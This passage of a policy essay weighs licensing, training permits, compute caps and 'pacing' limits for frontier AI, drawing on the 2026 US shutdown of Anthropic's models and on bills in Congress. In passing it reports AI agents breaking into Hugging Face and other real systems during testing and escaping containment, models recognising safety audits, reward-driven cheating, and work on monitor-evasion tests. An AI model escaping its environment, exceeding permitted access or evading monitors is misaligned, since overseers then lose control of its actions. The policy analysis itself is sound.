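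In the United States, the Constitution may dictate some of the procedures for approving models. Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any law licensing them should include free-speech protections either way. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short fixed time, and to go to court and bear the burden of proof if they wanted to ban a film. If judges treated weights the same way, Congress might not be able to make developers prove a model safe before publishing its weights. Constitutional protection could therefore be greatest for open-weight releases, which are also the hardest to reverse.

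Drug approval is the usual template for requiring approval before release. The US Food and Drug Administration examines a drug before sale, attaches conditions and can withdraw its approval later. But a standard review takes about ten months, and the drug then stays the same for decades. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by November, when a ten-month review of the first would still have been running.

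Developers also keep training models and giving them new tools after release, so within weeks customers may be using a version the agency never examined. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would require a new review after a "substantial modification", so the definition of that phrase would matter as much as the review itself. A definition based on compute would miss many dangerous changes, because fine-tuning takes so little compute. An agency could instead approve a model up to stated capability levels, and the approval would lapse if an update took the model past any of them.

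### The summer of 2026

Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

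The NSA's director decides which models count under the order, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not clearly qualify. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of the more restricted Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored worldwide access to Fable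 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The department acted after Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it perform cybersecurity tasks the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The government never publicly disclosed a specific threat. An unnamed White House official said in Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

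The order is the clearest recent case of a government forcing a leading developer to withdraw a model, whether or not the danger was real. The EU, whose procedure is much more careful, had sent only information requests by December.

The order's legal basis was export control, which Congress designed for goods and technology leaving the country. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so they can apply to a domestic service. The Atlantic Council considers them a poor fit. They normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order suspended a whole model for a whole class of people. Companies also have little protection in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind these controls, exempts decisions under it from the ordinary rules on court review of agencies.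 A company can mainly bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter listing Anthropic's commitments. The company would look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations. These commitments resemble the conditions of a licence, but the two sides negotiated them in private, so the next company can't tell what it would have to accept.

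On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The order's 30-day limit would not have helped OpenAI even if the framework had been ready, because it covers the time before trusted partners receive a model. OpenAI was waiting to move from partners to the public, and the order sets no limit for that stage.

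Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made the fullest argument that this is licensing in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public gets access. OpenAI complied voluntarily, but only after seeing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks before.

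The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether a developer in the framework could share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters for Europe because the Commission may need access to a model to evaluate it under the AI Act. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September, so any bar on sharing is not absolute.

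Conner is persuasive about the pressure on OpenAI, but "licensing" is a little generous because it suggests a rule that companies can read and follow. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, since the government had acted arbitrarily and after the fact. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, also criticizes the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to avoid accountability in court. Section 5(c) of the order gives nobody a right to sue over it, so a developer could not enforce even the 30-day limit in court.

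Governments can review models before release without keeping the thresholds for review secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably examine models with strong cyber abilities before release. US export rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. The government could likewise publish the level of automated hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test questions secret.

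Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### The proposals in Congress

Hashim and colleagues, who write for the news site Transformer, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The table sets these bills beside a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published on 16 October. The table's description of the draft follows Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model comes from the July 2026 version, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises.

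| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in July, since revised | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Under revision |
| Approval needed for every release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards | No |
| Who tests | Private verifiers with a government licence | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the companies | Private evaluators with no licence |
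| How the government stops a model | Commerce suspends or restricts development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" | It refuses approval | Commerce blocks the release, or issues an emergency order | Commerce asks a federal court for an order |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force under the revision | Stay in force | Stay in force | Federal law overrides those on frontier AI |

The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mainly on disclosure. Under its July version, a developer would have to publish a report on a model's capabilities and risks before or when it released the model. Violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A year-long violation could cost up to $365 million, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. But the regulator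 would set no binding safety standards, so a developer could publish an alarming report and still release the model unless the danger was imminent.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that sets up a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would effectively write the Trump administration's current approach into law. The act would rely on outside verifiers instead of government testers.

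Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, the strongest of the three. Government staff would test models before internal use as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Commerce would receive that power almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

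Anthropic's draft would make it hardest to block a model. The Next Web reported in October that the government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that the judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

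Anthropic promised to revise the clause that overrides state laws. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that included independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The outline goes further than the leaked draft, but it is not a bill.

These clauses would have mattered for the June models. If the July version of the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force at the time, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online, because a partial bypass that exposed abilities available elsewhere is hardly an imminent catastrophe. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on the day it had planned.

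Under the MONITOR Act, both companies would have needed approval before release, and OpenAI's 12-day wait would have been part of a legal procedure. But Fable 5's weakness was discovered after release, so the verifiers might well have approved the model, and the dispute would then have been about withdrawing that approval.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government testers would have been working inside Anthropic, and they might have found the bypass before Fable 5 went on sale. Nobody has yet written the standards that would determine whether Commerce would have blocked the model. But if Congress had passed the act in January 2026, only the emergency power would have been available in June, and the government would have struggled to show an immediate danger.

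Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge while Fable 5 stayed available. Commerce would probably have lost, because so many security experts disagreed with it.

Gottheimer and Lawler's narrower act would have allowed the NSA up to 60 days with GPT-5.6, five times as long as OpenAI waited. Another narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exclude any newly launched model, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would not have applied when OpenAI's agents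 broke into Hugging Face.

None of these outcomes would be secure if Commerce could still use export controls. If the department failed to meet the FRONTIER Act's test, or lost in court under Anthropic's draft, it might send another letter like the one it sent in June. Conner therefore wants disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority the government uses.

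A better rule would combine the speed of the June order with the safeguards in Anthropic's draft. Commerce could order a model offline at once, on published grounds, but the order would expire after perhaps ten days unless the department went to court and won. The judge would have to weigh both the danger of leaving the model online and the harm of removing it. This rule would keep a dangerous model off the market during the case and let a wrongly blocked one return within weeks.

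Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for these bills from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But if Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need dozens of Republican votes to override him, because an override takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In September, Trump dismissed the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a formal Republican backer, Maloy.

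### The case for licensing and the objections

The best-known academic defence of the idea is *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. They argued that frontier models pose three problems for ordinary regulation: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to make a released model reliably safe, and abilities spread quickly once somebody has them. If all three are true, a regulator that waits for harm will act too late. They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting first, and listed licensing among the ways to make companies comply.

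Licensing had industry support at the time. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models before the federal government turned against regulation and even opposed state laws. Later events have especially strengthened the argument about unexpected abilities. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all found that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

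Critics of OpenAI suspected that it wanted licences to keep competitors out. Approval would cost a small company a larger share of its revenue. If each application cost $5 million in testing and legal work, that would be 1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in California's law, but 0.01% for a company with $50 billion. Such a threshold would exempt most start-ups, so the burden would fall mainly on companies just above it.

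Regulatory capture can also happen through the evaluators. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, warns that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing evaluators helps, but if developers can still choose and pay them, lenient evaluators will get more work. The regulator could assign evaluators and recover the cost through a fee.

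The events of 2026 make the objection about political misuse harder to dismiss. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the company was fighting that decision in court when Commerce shut off its models. Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or demanding changes to a model's political content as a condition of approval. Published criteria, equal deadlines and a ban on approval conditions about lawful opinions would make such abuse easier to prove but would not prevent it, because officials could still cite technical reasons for delay.

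An approval rule will also sometimes block a safe model. In June, cybersecurity teams lost a useful tool for 19 days over a danger that many experts considered slight. Security expert Alex Stamos, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, thought many public models could do what alarmed the government.

Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer and its customers $500 million, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe from that model by more than 1 in 2,000. If a new frontier model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing such a disaster, the review needs to catch just over 5% of the dangerous cases. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, even a perfect review would not be worthwhile. People who disagree about that chance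 will therefore disagree about the review, and better tests will not settle the matter until they also measure how likely the disaster is.

The government has few people who could do the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had a $15 million appropriation. Trahan and Obernolte's first draft in June would have raised it to $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of its British counterpart's, though it praises the rigour of CAISI's evaluations.

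If five developers each submitted four models a year, CAISI could spend at most $750,000 on each review with its present budget, or $5 million with the larger one. If updated versions raised the number to 60 reviews a year, those limits would fall to $250,000 and about $1.7 million. If each review took 30 days, about five would be under way at any time. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that an approval requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Congress would therefore do better to fund the agency about a year before developers must start seeking approval than to start both at once.

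### Models that companies held back themselves

Before the June order, Anthropic had already voluntarily done something close to what a licensing authority would demand. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. By June it was selling Fable 5 to everyone with additional safeguards. In the autumn, OpenAI voluntarily canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse at staying within users' limits.

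Companies have advantages in making such decisions. They learn about a dangerous ability first, and they can withhold a model the same day without assembling a case file or holding a hearing. Limited release is also less of a loss to them than a ban, because their partners can still use the model and repair the weaknesses it finds before attackers learn of them. The June order provides for a similar sequence, in which the government gets access first, followed by trusted partners and then the public.

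Anthropic chose when the restriction would end. It could have ended it sooner if a competitor had released a similar model, and no law obliged the competitor to show restraint. Under prior approval, the end date would depend on evidence accepted by someone other than the developer, and the same requirement would apply to every developer. Lawmakers could keep the advantages of the voluntary approach by letting developers start limited releases on their own judgment, with notice to the regulator, and requiring approval only for release to the general public.

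## Limiting training and the pace of development

A rule that requires approval only for release leaves the trained model on the developer's own computers. Thieves can copy its weights, staff can use it to build its successor, and the model can escape, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did before it broke into Hugging Face. A government that wants to prevent these dangers has to act before or during training.

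### Notices, permits and checkpoints

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier. The run would take about 87 days and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost about $417 million. The AI Act requires the developer to notify the regulator of the run but does not require it to wait for a reply.

A training permit requirement would make the developer wait for the regulator's approval before starting to train. The regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to judge the preparations. It could ask how well the developer protects its weights, whether the training environment is cut off from the internet, who can stop the run, and how the previous model behaved. A developer might avoid any delay by applying while it was still assembling its chips.

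Checkpoints would let the regulator look at the model itself. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training, so they can stop a run and restart it from the last copy. A law could require a halt and tests after every 10^26 FLOP, which in this example means on days 29 and 58. If the tests took five days and the chips sat idle, each halt would cost $24 million, or about 6% of the cost of the run. The Code of Practice also has trigger points for testing, but each signatory sets its own and can keep training during the tests.

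Tests at a checkpoint can understate the danger, because a half-trained base model answers questions clumsily. Reinforcement learning, which comes later, can add much ability with very little compute, so checkpoints in that stage should depend on time or test scores rather than compute.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and the government could block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This is weaker than requiring a permit, because companies could proceed unless the government objected.

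Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the blocking power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is immature (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

### Why a compute cap wears out

A cap is simpler than a permit because it bars everyone, however careful, from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as developers find ways to get more out of each operation. If algorithms become g times more efficient every year, then after t years a cap of C allows models that would have required C × g^t when the law passed. At g = 3, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would after two years allow models that would originally have required 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

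Anthropic's own policy uses the figure of three to illustrate an ordinary year, in which compute also grows threefold. The latest measurement suggests that 2026 was not an ordinary year. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's capabilities were growing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

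METR measured capabilities, not efficiency, so we have to infer g. In Anthropic's example, doubling the speed of progress turns a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is g. Across METR's range, g would run from about 6 to 243. The high end is hard to believe and suggests that the conversion breaks down at that speed.

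| g | Basis | A 10^26 cap after one year | After two years | Time until the cap is ten times looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Anthropic's ordinary year | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 | 25 months |
| 6 | Low end of METR's range | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 15 months |
| 27 | METR's central estimate | 2.7 × 10^27 | 7.3 × 10^28 | 8 months |

A regulator could lower the cap each year to compensate. After two years, a cap that started at 10^26 would have to fall to about 10^25 if g = 3, and to 1.4 × 10^23 if g = 27. The second figure is close to the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A cap that low would forbid hundreds of models that nobody considers dangerous.

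A cap of 10^26 FLOP would also restrict the wrong models today. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The cap would have allowed those models and forbidden Grok 4, which was not markedly better than its smaller rivals. McCandlish wants regulators to consider capabilities and the speed of AI research as well as the size of single training runs. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP.

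Lifland prefers a cap on all the compute a company uses for AI research and development. This would also cover the experiments that human or AI researchers run to find better algorithms, so it would slow the growth of g. But the regulator would have to decide which of a company's computing counts as research, whereas a cap on training runs requires only the total compute used to train each model.

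### Limits on speed

The idea of limiting speed as well as size became prominent in 2026 under the name "pacing". The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, according to the project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

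In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

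The September plan had three steps: evaluators working permanently inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. It ruled out a halt to training. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about misalignment, but that an extra year or two now would be valuable. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

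The November essay proposed a specific waiting period as a form of "pacing." For 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company could not use it to improve future models, and an agency could extend the period. This would give human researchers time to study each model before it helped build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety and security research.

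In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Even those totals overstate the delay, because people and older models go on doing research during each wait. Lifland's group modelled the effect of applying the 60-to-90-day rule to every improvement from January 2027. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The distributions are very wide, but the medians suggest that a waiting period needs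 to be much longer to make a large difference.

The SAFE AI Act would instead let a regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, though probably not for the first 18 months. In that time, algorithms would become about 5 times as efficient if their efficiency triples each year (g = 3), and about 140 times as efficient if it grows 27-fold each year (g = 27). The regulator would also need to choose a unit of capability, and the two leading American developers disagree about which to use.

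### The perplexity dispute

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, testers take the probability it gave to the token that did come next, find the negative logarithm, and average the results over a large body of text. That average is the loss, or log-perplexity:

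loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave each one. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, its loss would be (0.22 + 1.61) ÷ 2, or about 0.92. Perplexity, where lower is better, is e raised to the loss. Here it is about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 47% between the first and last of these models. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go beyond a common limit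 until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor the models.

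Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. In Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic published its own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but a poor basis for a limit. The main problem is that reinforcement learning makes a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

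| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would therefore have missed nearly all the company's progress in that time.

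Developers could also game the measure, because the limit would give them a reason to want a worse test score, which is easy to get. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, so a developer could leave most code out of pre-training and teach the model to program afterward. It could also change its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 200. If the tokenizer cuts the passage into 286 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.70. If it cuts the passage into 250 longer tokens, the average is 0.80, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

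Measuring loss per character or byte would close that loophole, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has suggested doing so. Companies can already compare some models. Microsoft, for example, tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819. A regulator could go further by keeping a varied collection of unpublished text and running every developer's base model on it.

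Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. A cap on pre-training alone might push companies toward smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports the scores behind this worry, from automated audits in which Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misalignment and its much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 (lower is better). But the two models differ in more than size, and Kaplan concedes that models increasingly recognise such tests.

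Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. OpenAI's models rose 22 points on the index in about 11 months, from GPT-4o to o3. A growth limit of 12 points a year would have postponed o3 until about March 2026. To be fair to companies that are catching up, the limit should apply to the best model in the industry, not to each company's own record.

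The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested, since Pachocki had already admitted that perplexity ignores advances outside pre-training and is hard to compare across companies. Perplexity has an advantage over the index because a developer can watch the loss fall from hour to hour, so a limit on it can stop a run at a known moment, while a capability score comes when the model is finished. A sensible rule would use loss to limit pre-training and test scores to limit the reinforcement learning that follows, and a model would have to stay within both limits.

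### Runs that companies stopped

OpenAI has already shown that a company can pause training. On 18 August 2026, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training resumed without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

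Leaving the example cluster idle for those 11 days would have cost about $53 million, but the company could have used the chips for other work. Altman and Brockman write that the pause had "a real competitive cost". OpenAI decided what to stop, when to stop it and when conditions were good enough to resume. The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies could carry out a regulator's halt order, but weak evidence that they would accept a long one.

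Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment. Small-scale research continues (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In Lifland's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

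Both can be right, since a delay can lose a company sales while hardly slowing the technology. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay. At g = 3, a run that starts six weeks late is 13% more efficient than it would have been, and at g = 27 it is 46% more efficient. A legal pause that covered only large runs would lose much of its effect for the same reason.

Outsiders also cannot confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe the claim. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that the call to pace the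 frontier did not describe its own development timelines.

### Checking a limit from outside

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a regulator could start by requiring them to report their buyers, then calculate the most compute each buyer could use. This works well for small companies. A company with 10,000 of the example chips needs about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the regulator can rule out a secret run of that size in the previous six months.

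It works badly for the companies that matter most. A company with a million such chips can perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, mostly to serve customers. A secret training run of 10^26 operations would use only about 3% of that capacity.

Electricity use also provides some evidence of training. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 100,000-chip cluster needs 140 megawatts, which a grid operator would almost certainly notice. Pre-training also tends to draw power steadily for weeks, while the load from serving customers rises and falls with the time of day. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does for customers.

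Inspectors inside the company could settle many of these doubts by comparing logs of what each group of chips was doing with power and network records, and by examining saved copies of the weights. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors do, and Anthropic has begun to work with them. METR's study of Anthropic's pace is an early example of what such access allows, although Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions.

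A waiting period would be the hardest limit to check. Evaluators would have to read records of what staff asked a new model to do and decide whether each task was safety research, which the rule allows, or capability research, which it forbids. Work on making a model follow instructions reliably could count as either.

Training spread over many sites weakens all of these checks. A developer could divide the example run among ten data centres of 14 megawatts each, none of them conspicuous. Sites normally need very fast connections because they exchange data constantly, but newer methods let each site train alone for a while and then merge its results with the others. If the developer owns all the sites, chip records and company-wide logs still show the total, but if it rents them from different cloud companies through several subsidiaries, no single supplier sees more than a tenth of the run.

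A law can reduce this problem by counting compute per model rather than per site, and by requiring cloud companies to identify the real customer behind large orders. It can't do much about sites in countries that refuse to share their records.

### Agreements between competitors

Laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He admits that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint promise not to train beyond a certain point looks very much like a limit on technical development.

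In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had coordinated the size of the tanks for a fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, and so avoided competing to clean it better than the law required. Fines under EU competition law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, over three times the AI Act's ceiling for model providers. A developer could therefore risk a larger fine by slowing down with its rivals than by releasing a model recklessly on its own.

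Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination meant to limit output or protect established companies. On this view, carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful if they don't keep new companies out or stop existing ones from expanding.

An agreement among companies to use the same test for whether models evade their monitors would easily pass antitrust review, since each company could still build whatever it liked. An agreement by the leading companies to freeze their research budgets would probably fail, because customers would get worse products and the leaders would keep their market positions.

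Developers could agree to a shared ceiling on capability, such as not training below a loss of 0.70 until they could monitor the resulting models. A newcomer at 0.82 could still catch up, but a company about to overtake the others would have to stop, and customers would wait longer for better models. The companies would probably have to rely on the exemption in Article 101(3), which requires them to show that the restriction is indispensable, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and that substantial competition remains. A ceiling that ended automatically once they met a published safety milestone would be more likely to qualify than an open-ended one.

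Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in September that she would bring the leading developers together to discuss pacing. An invitation from officials does not by itself make an agreement lawful. But the Commission enforces both the AI Act and EU competition law, so before the companies negotiate, it could publish guidance on which terms it would accept.

Legislation would remove most of the competition-law difficulty, because Article 101 does not apply to conduct that a law requires. Until then, each company can set its own limits and publish its measurements, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with their loss curves. A pledge to stop only if named rivals also stop is riskier, because a competition authority might treat it as an offer that the rivals accept by slowing down.

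## Making limits hold across borders and for open models

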